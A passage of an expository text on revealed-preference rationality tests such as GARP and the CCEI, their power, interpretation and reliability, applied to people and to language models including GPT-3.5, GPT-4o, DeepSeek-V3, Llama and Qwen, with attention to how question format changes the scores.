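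More rounds do not increase a test's power if the budget lines never cross. When one budget lies entirely inside another, the bundle chosen from the larger budget is too expensive for the smaller one, so the two choices can't contradict each other. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, cite earlier work that makes this point about annual household spending. Incomes grow from year to year while relative prices stay fairly stable, so a household can pass GARP without facing much of a test.

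The same simulation also gives a baseline for the indices. In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, 25,000 simulated choosers had an average CCEI of 0.60. A CCEI of 0.98 would be far above chance on those budgets, but it would be the average for a random chooser on the two budgets at the start of this section.

Uniform choice is a crude model of someone who isn't maximising utility, because real choices tend to cluster. When people divide money with a stranger, many split it equally or keep it all. Some researchers therefore draw the simulated choices from those that real subjects made. Where choices cluster also affects a test's power. In the two-round test, someone might aim for equal amounts of both goods and miss slightly each time, with either direction equally likely. Each choice then falls on the wrong side of the crossing point half the time, so this person violates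 GARP with probability 1/4, more than twice as often as the uniform chooser, although the violations are tiny.

Andreoni and colleagues compare two experiments. In one, subjects divided money with a partner, and fewer than 10 per cent violated GARP. In the other, subjects traded off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, and violations were more common. Andreoni and colleagues argue that the sharing experiment can still be considered the more efficient design, because its budget lines crossed near the bundles people tended to choose.

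### Subtracting what would have passed anyway

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, address the same ambiguity in a pass, which may be a success for economic theory or a sign that almost any behaviour would have passed. They use a measure of predictive success that the economist Reinhard Selten had justified from axioms in 1991:

predictive success = pass rate − share of possible behaviour that passes.

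If every point on a budget line counts equally, the second term is one minus Bronars's power. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a population of random choosers scores 0 on average however easy or hard the test is.

Suppose 95 of 100 people pass the two-round test. Random choosers pass it 89 per cent of the time, so predictive success is 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If 80 of 100 people pass the 24-round version, which random choosers pass less than 2 per cent of the time, predictive success is about 0.78. The lower pass rate is much better evidence of utility maximisation. Beatty and Crawford found that subtracting the random pass rate can radically change the conclusions drawn from a panel of real data.

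Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the burden of proof. Researchers usually presume that a consumer maximises utility until the data show otherwise, so a weak test rarely rejects rationality. Cherchye et al. instead take random behaviour as the null hypothesis and use a permutation method to work out what it would look like. A researcher can claim approximate utility maximisation only by rejecting randomness, and if the test is too weak to do that, the question remains open.

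### Two goods cannot reveal a longer cycle

When there are only two goods, even a test with high power against random choice can't check for longer cycles among choices that never contradict each other in pairs. Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that such cycles can't occur with two goods.

Suppose someone's choices form a cycle of three, with A revealed preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, but no two of the choices contradict each other. With two goods, relative prices are a single ratio, so one of the three price ratios lies between the other two or equals one of them. We can label the cycle so that B is the bundle chosen at that ratio.

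- At B's prices, C costs no more than B, because the buyer could have afforded it. A costs more than B, since otherwise A and B would contradict each other. So A costs more than C.
- At C's prices, A costs no more than C, because the buyer could have afforded it.
- At A's prices, C costs more than A, since otherwise A and C would contradict each other.

A therefore costs no more than C at either A's prices or C's prices. But B's prices are a weighted sum of those two sets of prices, so A can't cost more than C at B's prices, which contradicts the first point.

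With three goods, no set of prices has to lie between the other two, so the argument fails. A two-good experiment therefore could never detect the fruit buyer's kind of inconsistency, however high its power. A perfect score on 25 two-good budgets is evidence about pairs of choices and gives no separate information about whether the same chooser's choices would form a cycle with three or more goods.

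### Echenique's objection to the CCEI

The meaning of a CCEI of 0.80 is unclear even when the test is powerful. Most empirical papers say that a buyer with this score wastes 20 per cent of their income, and treat a buyer with a lower score as more irrational. Echenique (2022) disputes both interpretations in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*.

He argues that spending is wasteful only if the buyer could have had the same thing for less. That thing can't be utility, since no utility function fits the choices, but it might be the bundles themselves. In his example, scaled up to budgets of 100, a buyer takes (40, 80) at prices (0.5, 1) and (100, 0) at prices (1, 0.5). At the other round's prices, the first bundle would have cost 80 and the second 50, so the CCEI is 0.80. Buying each bundle in the other round would have cut total spending from 200 to 130. This saving of 35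 per cent is the pair's money pump index, and it differs from the 20 per cent in the usual description of the CCEI.

His objection to ranking people by the CCEI starts from unstable preferences, which he regards as the natural general model of irrational consumption. A buyer has two selves, Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, who take turns to shop. Each spends fixed shares of the budget on each good, which is consistent behaviour for either self alone. One example has four goods, with prices (2, 3, 1, 1) when Hyde shops and (1, 1, 2, 3) when Jekyll does. Hyde spends a share ½ + θ on good 1 and the rest on good 2, and Jekyll does the same with goods 3 and 4. (This leaves out a tiny adjustment that ensures both selves always want more of every good.) Echenique measures instability by the ordinary geometric distance between the two lists of spending shares, and gets

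instability = √(1 + 4θ²) and CCEI = 5/12 + θ/6.

As θ increases from 0 towards ½, instability rises from 1 to about 1.41 and the CCEI rises from 0.42 to 0.50, so a buyer with less stable preferences appears more rational by this measure.

This reversal depends on how one measures distance. When the other self takes over, all of the money moves to different goods whatever the value of θ, so these buyers would be equally unstable under a measure based on the share of spending that moves. Echenique concedes that his measure is arbitrary, though he considers it reasonable, and he gives another example that avoids the problem.

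Two consumers, Alice and Bob, both have a CCEI of 0.80, although a single preference explains nine of Alice's ten choices and only five of Bob's. Each has 100 to spend per round, and prices alternate between (1/3, 1) in odd rounds and (1/2, 1/2) in even ones. Both consumers switch between two preferences, Hyde and Jekyll. Hyde spends 10 per cent of the budget on the first good and 90 per cent on the second, and Jekyll does the opposite. Bob is Hyde in every odd round and Jekyll in every even one, while Alice is Hyde for nine rounds and Jekyll only in the tenth. Both therefore produce the same contradiction. As Hyde, they buy (30, 90) at the odd prices, when (180, 20) would have cost 80. As Jekyll, they buy (180, 20) at the even prices, when (30, 90) would have cost 60.

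The Houtman–Maks index does differ between them, at 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob. The money pump index of the contradiction between Hyde's and Jekyll's bundles is 0.30 for both Alice and Bob. Echenique also cites a 2018 study which found that low CCEI values often come from a single observation, so cases like Alice's occur in practice.

The same pair of selves can also get very different scores on different budgets. In a three-good example, Hyde spends 98 per cent on the second good and Jekyll 98 per cent on the third, and each spends 1 per cent on each of the other two goods. If Hyde faces prices (1, 1, 0.1) and Jekyll faces (1, 0.1, 1), the CCEI is about 0.2. If Jekyll faces (0.1, 1, 1), the choices don't contradict each other at all. The two sets of budgets differ only in how the goods are labelled, so random choosers do equally well on both. Equal power is therefore not enough to make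 scores from two experiments comparable.

He adds that equal steps in the CCEI needn't correspond to equal changes in behaviour. Improvements from 0.50 to 0.55 and from 0.80 to 0.85 may involve very different changes in the underlying preferences, which is a problem for any regression that treats them as the same.

### The CCEI as overspending on a target

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index by defining waste precisely. Afriat first applied the idea to production. If a factory could have made the same output from inputs that cost 10 per cent less, it is 90 per cent cost-efficient. A consumer's "output" is utility, which nobody observes, so a claim about a consumer's efficiency has to hold either for some utility function or for all of them.

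Polisson and Quah consider utility functions that are continuous and always increase with the amount of each good. They show that a CCEI of 0.90 then means two things, up to an arbitrarily small margin:

- There is a utility function under which the buyer could never have reached the same utility in a round while saving more than 10 per cent of that round's spending.
- Under every utility function, there is at least one round in which the buyer could have reached the same utility and saved 10 per cent.

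Pair A has a CCEI of 0.80, so under every utility function the buyer overspends by about 20 per cent in at least one of the two rounds. But under at least one utility function, the buyer overspends only in the second round, by just over 20 per cent, which is about 10 per cent of total spending across both rounds. Describing a CCEI of 0.80 as "wasting 20 per cent of income" can therefore overstate what the index establishes.

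This reading also explains why the index does not measure how much a buyer could save by swapping purchases between rounds. Polisson and Quah describe a buyer who takes (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). These choices satisfy GARP, yet buying the larger bundle when prices were low would have reduced total spending from 10 to 8. The index allows for this because the buyer may want more in one round than in another, as people want more food during a festival even if prices are higher. It tests only whether the buyer reached each round's level of utility as cheaply as possible at that round's prices.

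Polisson and Quah conclude that the index presents no interpretive difficulties. They and Echenique disagree little about what the number means, since Echenique had read a 2021 version of their note and recommended that applied researchers adopt its wording. But their result doesn't rank buyers by how irrational they are. Alice and Bob both overspend by 20 per cent in at least one round, and the CCEI doesn't show how many rounds are affected. Echenique's examples are more relevant than Polisson and Quah's argument for a researcher who wants to know whether a language model has one stable set of preferences, because that researcher is looking for the difference between Alice and Bob.

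### Where the 0.95 threshold comes from

Few data sets pass GARP exactly, so many studies count a chooser as rational if the CCEI is at least 0.95, a threshold that has no derivation. Varian (1990) wrote in a footnote to *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* that what counts as a small departure from optimal behaviour depends on the problem, but that 5 per cent, the "magic number" of significance tests, was probably a reasonable choice. According to Echenique, Varian suggested 0.95 in a 1993 paper for "sentimental reasons" and acknowledged that it had no real basis.

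Varian's 1990 paper is an odd source for the 0.95 threshold, because its main argument is that economists should judge departures from optimising behaviour by their economic size rather than their statistical significance. A 5 per cent significance level is how often a test would reject a true hypothesis, whereas a CCEI of 0.95 refers to a share of a budget and implies no error rate.

The choice of threshold can greatly change how many subjects count as rational. Andreoni and colleagues describe an experiment with five budgets and six kinds of orange juice in which 30 per cent of subjects violated GARP but only 15 per cent had a CCEI below 0.95, so using the threshold halved the number of subjects classed as irrational. Chen and colleagues estimated preferences only for GPT-3.5 runs and people who scored at least 0.95, so a stricter or looser cut-off would have changed their sample. In the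 three-good experiment that Aguiar and Kashaev analysed, even the average CCEI, 0.870, was below 0.95.

The 0.95 threshold is also easier to reach by chance on some budgets than on others. In the two-round test, a random chooser scores below 0.95 only if both bundles would have cost less than 95 in the other round. The probability is 0.3 for each bundle, so 91 per cent of random choosers reach the threshold. On budgets like those in the physician study, where random choosers average 0.60, a score of 0.95 is much harder to reach by chance. A study that reports how many choosers reach 0.95 should also report how many random choosers do.

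### How repeatable the scores are

Economists have used these indices to compare people and to look for links between their scores and income, education or brain activity. This assumes that a person who scores high today would also score high tomorrow. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, using eight data sets with more than 1,600 people in total.

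Three of the data sets came from new online experiments in which people repeatedly divided money between themselves and their best friend at varying exchange rates. In the first experiment, 53 participants made 20 choices per measurement. In the second, which was preregistered, 148 participants made 40. Participants in both experiments completed three versions of the task twice each, with the options shown as points on a diagram, as a slider or as a list of bundles. About five months later, 97 of the 148 returned to do the diagram version again. The other five data sets came from published studies and included choices about food and risk.

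Nitsch and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. None of their estimates reached 0.75, where good reliability starts under the standard they adopted. That standard treats values from 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate and values below 0.5 as poor.

| Comparison | CCEI | Houtman–Maks index |
|---|---|---|
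| Same task version, repeated in one session (148 people) | 0.43 to 0.52 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Different task versions (148 people) | 0.37 and 0.41 | 0.28 and 0.32 |
| Diagram version, five months apart (97 people) | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Published data sets | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.16 to 0.69 |

Weak tests don't explain why the scores couldn't reliably distinguish one person from another. In the experiment with 148 people, more than 99.9 per cent of simulated choosers, whose choices were drawn from the participants' own, violated GARP, so the test could easily distinguish people from random choosers.

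Nitsch and colleagues think reliability was low mainly because people differ too little in their scores. Most participants were highly consistent, so even modest noise could change their ranking. To test whether careless mistakes were to blame instead, they let the returning participants revise some of their choices, but reliability did not improve. The population average predicted a person's next score about twice as accurately as that person's own previous score did.

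Their argument about noise is more tentative. For tests with at least 20 choices, repeated CCEI scores from the same person typically varied by about 15 per cent of their average. That is roughly 0.13 for someone who averages 0.9, enough to move them across the 0.95 threshold. An earlier experiment, *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, found almost no correlation between two measurements of the CCEI (−0.03) or the money pump index (0.02), and a correlation of about 0.3 for the Houtman–Maks index. Low variation between people did not explain the result. The study suggests that the Houtman–Maks index may do better because single extreme choices affect it less.

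These figures don't transfer directly to language models. The intraclass correlation depends on how much the members of a group differ, and a group of models might differ far more than a group of people. If one model scores 0.70 and another 0.99 across many runs, the low reliability of human scores is no reason to doubt the difference. But a gap between 0.98 and 0.99 from one run each could be noise.

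Researchers can also repeat a test on a model much more cheaply than on a person. If a single score has a reliability of 0.5 and the errors are independent, the standard formula gives the average of ten scores a reliability of about 0.91. But the repetitions have to vary something, because a model set to give its most probable answer will answer the same prompt in nearly the same way every time. Repeating that prompt doesn't show how the model would respond to new prices or a different layout. Averaging also can't remove the effect of a layout that all the runs share, and people's scores agreed less across layouts than across repeated tests with the same layout. A ranking of models therefore needs several question formats as well as many runs.

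## GPT-3.5 on 25 budgets in four domains

Chen and colleagues circulated what they describe as the first study of GPT's economic rationality in May 2023. They ran a matching experiment on people in July and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later that year. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI has long since replaced it, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) tested a different kind of task, judging probabilities from evidence, and found that GPT-3.5 did worse than people, GPT-4 about as well, and GPT-4o better. The 2023 study is still useful because later researchers reused its task and because the same model scored very differently when the wording changed.

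### The task

In each round, GPT-3.5 had 100 points to divide between two goods. The question gave an exchange rate for each good, for example 0.8 dollars per point put into asset A and 0.2 dollars per point put into asset B. At those rates, a dollar from A costs 1.25 points and a dollar from B costs 5 points, and the GARP test uses these prices. A program drew the two rates at random between 0.1 and 1, to two decimal places, with at least one no lower than 0.5. Each data set contained 25 rounds.

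The goods differed between four domains:

- Risk: returns from two assets, each with a 50 per cent chance of being the one that pays.
- Time: dollars today and a check that can be cashed in a month.
- Social: dollars for the decision-maker and dollars for an anonymous stranger.
- Food: kilograms of ham and kilograms of tomatoes.

Chen and colleagues ran each domain 100 times, for 10,000 choices in all. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0, so the 100 runs differ mainly because their prices differ.

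Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to act as "a human decision maker", use its best judgment and give an answer in every round. Without such instructions, the model might reply that an AI cannot make decisions. They excluded the refusals that still occurred. They also told the model to reply only with the two numbers of points, so it could not write out a calculation before choosing. To check that it understood the task, they asked it three test questions per domain, 25 times each, and found no misunderstandings.

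It is unclear whether GPT-3.5 could see its earlier choices while making later ones. The instructions announced 25 rounds, and Chen and colleagues write in the appendix that they sent the questions "continuously, without interruption". This suggests a single conversation, but a model reached through a programming interface sees earlier rounds only if the researcher's program sends them again, and the appendix doesn't state whether it did. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to newer models and let them see the earlier dialogue. Two of these researchers had worked on the 2023 study, but that doesn't establish what the earlier program did.

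Whether the earlier rounds were in GPT-3.5's context affects what a high score means. If they were, GPT-3.5 could have stayed consistent by following the pattern of its previous answers. If they were not, each answer depended only on that round's prices, and the consistency must come from a stable way of turning prices into points. In that second case, Andrews's conditions for treating a CCEI of 1 as a GARP pass would be closer to being met, although rounding prices to two decimals still breaks one of them.

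For the human comparison, Chen and colleagues preregistered an experiment and recruited 347 people from a representative US sample on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They randomly assigned each person to the original task or one of two variations described below. Judging by the sample sizes in their regressions, 115 people did the original task, and 111 and 121 did the variations. Everyone made 100 choices across all four domains, which appeared in random order. The median person finished in 30.5 minutes, which allows at most about 18 seconds per choice. Each person earned $6, and one in 30 also received a bonus that could depend on one of their choices, though the food choices were hypothetical.

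### Near-perfect consistency

On the original task, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in every domain. The table's pass rates for people are the predictive success scores in the appendix plus 0.1 percentage points, because 0.1 per cent of random choosers satisfy GARP and the scores subtract that share.

| Domain | Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5 | Mean CCEI, people | GPT-3.5 runs with no violation | People with no violation |
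|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.980 | 95% | 61% |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.985 | 89% | 79% |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.967 | 81% | 52% |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.963 | 92% | 43% |

The gap looks small in the mean CCEI and large in the pass rates because most violations in both groups are minor. Among the GPT-3.5 runs that scored below 1, the average CCEI works out at roughly 0.95 to 0.99, depending on the domain. GPT-3.5 also did better on the Houtman–Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices in all four domains, although Chen and colleagues report those differences as significant only at the 10 per cent level, against 1 per cent for the CCEI.

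The budgets were demanding enough to make these scores informative. Chen and colleagues found that 99.9 per cent of random choosers violated GARP. They also compared each CCEI with the average for random choosers on the same budgets. GPT-3.5 exceeded that average by 0.274 to 0.281, so random choosers must have averaged about 0.72.

Chen and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with 19 earlier studies of people, whose average CCEIs ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.918. The model scored about 0.08 above that mean in every domain, but its lead over Chen and colleagues' own participants, who answered the same questions in July 2023, was between 0.012 (time) and 0.036 (food). The comparison with earlier studies is much less reliable because those studies used other budgets and, as Echenique notes, the CCEI depends on the budgets a chooser faces.

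Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 left the CCEI about the same but increased the share of invalid answers to 4.7 and 9.8 per cent respectively. Chen and colleagues analysed only the valid answers. Giving the model a different age, sex, education or ethnicity had no significant effect on the CCEI either.

#### One hundred runs of one chooser

The 100 runs in each domain are not comparable to 100 people, because the runs seem to share similar preferences. Chen and colleagues built 10,000 artificial choosers, each from 25 choices drawn at random across GPT-3.5's runs. If the runs had followed different preferences, mixing them would have produced many contradictions. In the risk domain, only 7.9 per cent of the mixed choosers violated GARP, compared with 5 per cent of the actual runs. The figures for food were 8.5 and 8 per cent. For time and social choices, about 26 per cent of the mixed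 choosers violated GARP. When the researchers mixed different people's choices in the same way, the share was between 95 and 99.8 per cent.

GPT-3.5 therefore behaved like one chooser facing many sets of prices. The study's very small p-values show that it would probably score high again on new prices with the same prompt, but not how another model or prompt would score.

### A rule that passes without looking at the prices

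A high CCEI can come from a habit as well as from a preference. Chen and colleagues were concerned that the model's choices might cluster in one part of the budget line, so they checked whether it bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. For each run, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the log quantity ratio and the log price ratio over the 25 rounds. This correlation depends only on how the rounds rank on each ratio. It equals −1 if ordering the rounds from highest to lowest relative price of good A also orders them from lowest to highest relative quantity of A.

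GPT-3.5 averaged −0.984 for risk (humans averaged −0.826), −0.966 for time (humans −0.788), −0.951 for social (humans −0.681) and −0.992 for food (humans −0.673). Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the model responds to prices more reasonably than people do.

But a chooser who always puts 50 points on each good passes both checks perfectly. Suppose a point buys M units of good A or N units of good B. Putting s points on A buys a = sM units of A and b = (100 − s)N units of B. The product of the two quantities is then

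a × b = MN × s(100 − s).

The factor MN is fixed within a round, and s(100 − s) is largest at s = 50 whatever the prices. The equal split therefore always maximises the utility function a × b, so it satisfies GARP on every set of budgets. Its CCEI and Houtman–Maks index are 1, and its money pump index is 0.

The correlation follows just as directly. Fifty points buy 50M units of A and 50N units of B, so the quantity ratio a/b is M/N. The price of a unit of A is 1/M points and the price of a unit of B is 1/N, so the price ratio is N/M. One ratio is the inverse of the other, and therefore

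ln(a/b) = −ln(price of A / price of B).

A program that always answered "50, 50" would beat GPT-3.5 on both measures without using the prices. Its 25 rounds would all lie on a straight falling line, with a rank correlation of exactly −1. This is because the task asks for points rather than quantities. A fixed number of points buys less of a good when its price rises, so demand slopes downward even if the chooser ignores the price.

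### Evidence that GPT-3.5 did more than split equally

The preference estimates are more informative here, because they measure how strongly the choices responded to prices, and not just in which direction. Chen and colleagues fitted a standard utility function with two parameters,

U(a, b) = [α a^ρ + (1 − α) b^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The weight α measures how much the chooser favours one good, with 0.5 for no favouritism. The curvature ρ measures how willing the chooser is to replace one good with the other. At ρ = 1 the goods are perfect substitutes, and the chooser puts all the points on whichever gives more for its price. As ρ becomes very negative, the chooser insists on fixed proportions. Maximising this function subject to the budget gives

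ln(a/b) = [ln(price of A / price of B) + ln((1 − α)/α)] / (ρ − 1).

The slope of this line is 1/(ρ − 1). Equal splitting has a slope of −1, which requires ρ = 0, and α = 0.5 for the split to be even. With ρ = 0.49, the slope is about −1.96. If the relative price of A doubles, an equal splitter's relative quantity of A halves, while a chooser with ρ = 0.49 cuts it to about a quarter. When A costs twice as much as B, that chooser puts about 34 points on A and 66 on B. The rank correlation is −1 for both choosers, so it doesn't distinguish them, but the estimate of ρ does.

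The table gives the estimates from pooling all the choices. The weight is on the better outcome in the risk domain, today in the time domain, oneself in the social domain and ham in the food domain.

| Domain | Weight, GPT-3.5 | Weight, people | Curvature, GPT-3.5 | Curvature, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Time | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Social | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
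| Food | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

The standard errors on the model's curvature are between 0.002 and 0.004, small enough to rule out a value of 0. GPT-3.5 moved its points towards the cheaper good rather than just splitting them equally.

GPT-3.5 may still have followed a very simple rule. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, a utility maximiser divides the points in the same ratio as the two exchange rates in the question. If a point buys 0.8 of A or 0.2 of B, it puts 80 points on A and 20 on B. This rule maximises √a + √b, so it too satisfies GARP and gives a correlation of −1. The estimates of ρ and α for GPT-3.5 are close to 0.5, though their standard errors are small enough that most differ from 0.5 by more than chance. One test question used the rates 0.8 and 0.2, and the replies printed in the appendix put 75 points on today, 80 on oneself and 70 on ham.

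The similarity across domains also suggests that GPT-3.5 was following a rule about numbers. People's curvature ranged from 0.330 for sharing money to 0.981 for waiting a month, as one would expect if attitudes to strangers and to delay are largely unrelated. For GPT-3.5, all four estimates were between 0.466 and 0.520, and all four weights were within about 0.01 of an even balance, so it treated a stranger's income, a delayed check and a kilogram of tomatoes almost the same way. A single preference could produce this, but so could copying the ratio of two numbers. The model's stated reasons don't help much in deciding between these explanations. In the food reply, it justified 70 points for ham partly by saying that "meat is more expensive", but at the stated rates ham cost a quarter as much as tomatoes.

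### Turning the prices upside down

Much of the consistency disappeared when Chen and colleagues changed how they presented the same budgets. In one variation, they changed the price framing by stating how many points one dollar or kilogram costs, instead of how many dollars or kilograms one point buys. For example, 0.8 dollars per point became 1.25 points per dollar. Rounding these prices to two decimals altered them by at most half a per cent, so the budgets were economically almost the same.

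In the other variation, GPT-3.5 chose from a menu of eleven bundles on the budget line. The bundles ranged from spending all points on one good to spending them all on the other, in steps of ten points.

| Domain | Mean CCEI, original | Mean CCEI, points per unit | Mean CCEI, eleven options | Correlation, original | Correlation, points per unit | Correlation, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
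| Risk | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 | −0.984 | −0.053 | −0.589 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 | −0.966 | −0.116 | −0.497 |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 | −0.951 | 0.267 | −0.519 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 | −0.992 | −0.499 | −0.533 |

The worst result came from the social domain with prices in points per unit, where 88 per cent of runs scored below 0.9. The average CCEI was 0.698, slightly below the 0.72 that random choosers scored on budgets of this kind. On Polisson and Quah's reading of the index, a run with a score of 0.698 overspent by about 30 per cent in at least one round, whatever increasing utility function one assumes. The low average may be because GPT-3.5 tended to buy more of whichever good was more expensive, as the positive correlation indicates. Like the choices of the buyer in pair A, this pattern produces more serious contradictions than choosing at random.

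In the test questions for this variation, GPT-3.5 converted the prices correctly, calculating that 90 points at 1.25 points per dollar return 72 dollars. It wrote out the division there, but the instructions for the actual rounds allowed only numbers of points. In the original wording, the larger number marks the better deal, so a model can respond sensibly without any calculation, but in the alternative wording it marks the worse deal.

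The printed replies to the allocation question illustrate the effect, although there is only one for each domain. At the same prices as in the original version, 1.25 and 5 points, GPT-3.5 put 40 points on today instead of 75, 100 on itself instead of 80, and 80 on ham instead of 70. These replies do not follow a single rule.

#### Menus as a possible excuse

Part of the fall with eleven options could be an artefact, since a buyer who can only choose from a short menu may violate GARP while maximising utility. But the steps of ten points limit how much this can explain. If another bundle would have cost 90 points or less at some round's prices, that round's menu included a better option. Rounding the points the bundle needs for good A up to the next multiple of ten uses fewer than ten extra points, so the rest of the 100 buys more of good B than the bundle contains. A chooser who always prefers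 more must therefore rank the option chosen in that round above the bundle.

Every comparison that survives at e = 0.9 is then a true preference, so these comparisons can't form a cycle. Someone who maximises an increasing utility function on such menus therefore always has a CCEI of at least 0.9. GPT-3.5 fell below 0.9 in 51 per cent of the runs for risk, 32 per cent for time, 33 per cent for social and 55 per cent for food. The menu can't explain any of these low scores.

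This calculation assumes that the options lay on the budget line, as Chen and colleagues describe. Taken literally, the formula in their appendix would give an option with 100 units of good B where the budget allows only 20. The formula is probably missing a bracket, and anyone repeating the experiment should correct it.

#### People were more robust

People also became less consistent in the variations, but by much less. In the appendix regressions, which combine the four domains, the alternative price framing lowered people's CCEI by 0.027 and GPT-3.5's by 0.154. The menus lowered people's by 0.009, which is within the range of chance, and GPT-3.5's by 0.147. (For risk and time taken separately, Chen and colleagues do report significant declines among people with both variations.)

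GPT-3.5 outscored people in only one of the three formats that Chen and colleagues tried. Averaged over the domains, it scored higher on the original task (0.998 versus 0.974), but lower with prices in points per unit (0.844 versus about 0.947) and with menus (0.851 versus about 0.965). Chen and colleagues still wrote in a January 2025 summary that GPT outperforms people in rationality scores, though they also warned about framing.

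### Equal splits and all-or-nothing answers

Chen and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism, but they offer a conjecture they call speculative. A model facing an unfamiliar price format may fall back on the midpoint because phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in texts about dividing things. With an unfamiliar menu, it may pick the first or last option because texts that list options often include phrases such as "all or nothing".

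The midpoint half of the conjecture doesn't fit the scores. As shown above, choosing the midpoint in every round gives a CCEI of 1 and a correlation of −1, so GPT-3.5 would have stayed at the top of both measures if it had always split equally. With prices in points per unit, its correlations were instead close to zero for risk and time and positive for social. Even picking the number of points at random would tend to give a negative correlation, because the same points buy less of a more expensive good. Since its correlations were not negative, GPT-3.5 probably put more points on the more expensive good.

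The appendix plots, which show each good's share of the total quantity against the price ratio, support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues describe the responses in this condition as disordered and flatter than in the original task. Equal splits would also look somewhat flatter, because they respond less to prices than the original choices did, but they would form a clean falling curve. At most, GPT-3.5 chose the midpoint in some rounds, and its choices in the others must account for most of the contradictions.

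Dividing the points in the ratio of the printed numbers fits the flatness better. With prices of 1.25 and 5, this rule puts 20 points on A and 80 on B, which buys 16 units of each. It always buys equal quantities, so the plot would be completely flat. But always buying equal quantities is also perfectly consistent, so the rule can't explain the low CCEIs unless GPT-3.5 applied it erratically. The printed replies of 40, 100 and 80 points for good A don't follow it either. Each of these simple rules would have passed, so any explanation of the drop has to include that GPT-3.5 didn't apply one rule throughout.

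The all-or-nothing half has better support. In the plots for the menu condition, Chen and colleagues found significantly more choices at the ends of the budget line. Extreme choices can still satisfy GARP, as when someone always takes the last option or always puts everything on the cheaper good. Contradictions arise when the model switches between the ends for reasons unrelated to price, and they are large. Suppose it spends all 100 points on B when a point buys 0.8 of A or 0.2 of B, and all 100 on A when the rates are reversed. It gets 20 units each time, but the other bundle would have cost only 25 points, so this pair of choices brings the CCEI down to 0.25. A milder mistake at the same prices, putting 60 points on the more expensive good each time, causes no contradiction.

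This may be why the two measures rank the variations differently. For risk, GPT-3.5 responded to prices much better with menus than with prices in points per unit (−0.589 against −0.053), yet its CCEI was lower with menus (0.843 against 0.901). A few wrong choices at the ends of the line can lower the CCEI more than many near the middle. The menu effect may be a weakness of less capable models, since Wang and colleagues later found it only in the two smaller of the four models they tested.

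## Four later models and the effect of question format

GPT-3.5 was an early model, so later models might not share its trouble with unfamiliar formats. Wang and colleagues checked this in 2025 by giving the risk and social tasks to four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek's V3, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The last two are small, with about 8 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Newer models have since replaced all four.

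In the baseline condition, a model divided 100 points between two accounts in each of 25 rounds. Wang and colleagues ran this 100 times per model and domain. They asked one question at a time and kept all earlier dialogue in the model's context, a multi-turn format. The model could choose any number of points but, like GPT-3.5, had to reply with just the two numbers. The prompt gave a worked example and explained that one randomly chosen round would determine the model's hypothetical payoff. The only invalid answers came from one Llama run.

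The next tests each changed one feature of the question format. In the single-turn condition, one prompt contained all 25 rounds. In the menu condition, the model picked from 21 listed allocations. The table gives the mean CCEIs.

| Model and domain | Baseline | Single-turn | Menu of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
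| DeepSeek-V3, social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

In the baseline, GPT-4o and DeepSeek scored higher in both domains than the people Chen and colleagues had tested. Qwen scored higher than people only in the social domain, and Llama scored lower than people in the risk domain. All four models scored significantly higher than simulated random choosers.

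Wang and colleagues also report that all four models pass a "Turing test". They repeatedly drew one CCEI from a model's runs and one from the human data, and asked which was more likely to have come from a person. A model that always scores 1 passes easily, because more than half the people in each domain had no violations, which makes 1 the most common human score. The model's score is therefore always at least as likely to have come from a person as the human score it is paired with.

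The risk scores are also harder to interpret because the prompt told the model to find solutions that "maximize your payoff", while the social prompt asked for solutions "that you like most". Taken literally, the risk instruction means putting all 100 points on the asset with the higher return, which is perfectly consistent. A perfect risk score may therefore show that a model can follow an instruction to pursue the experimenter's objective.

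### All 25 rounds in one prompt

The single-turn format greatly lowered both small models' scores. Chen and colleagues' random choosers averaged about 0.72 on budgets of this kind, so Qwen's 0.739 for risk and Llama's 0.756 for social choices are close to chance. The large models' scores hardly changed, with slight rises for social choices.

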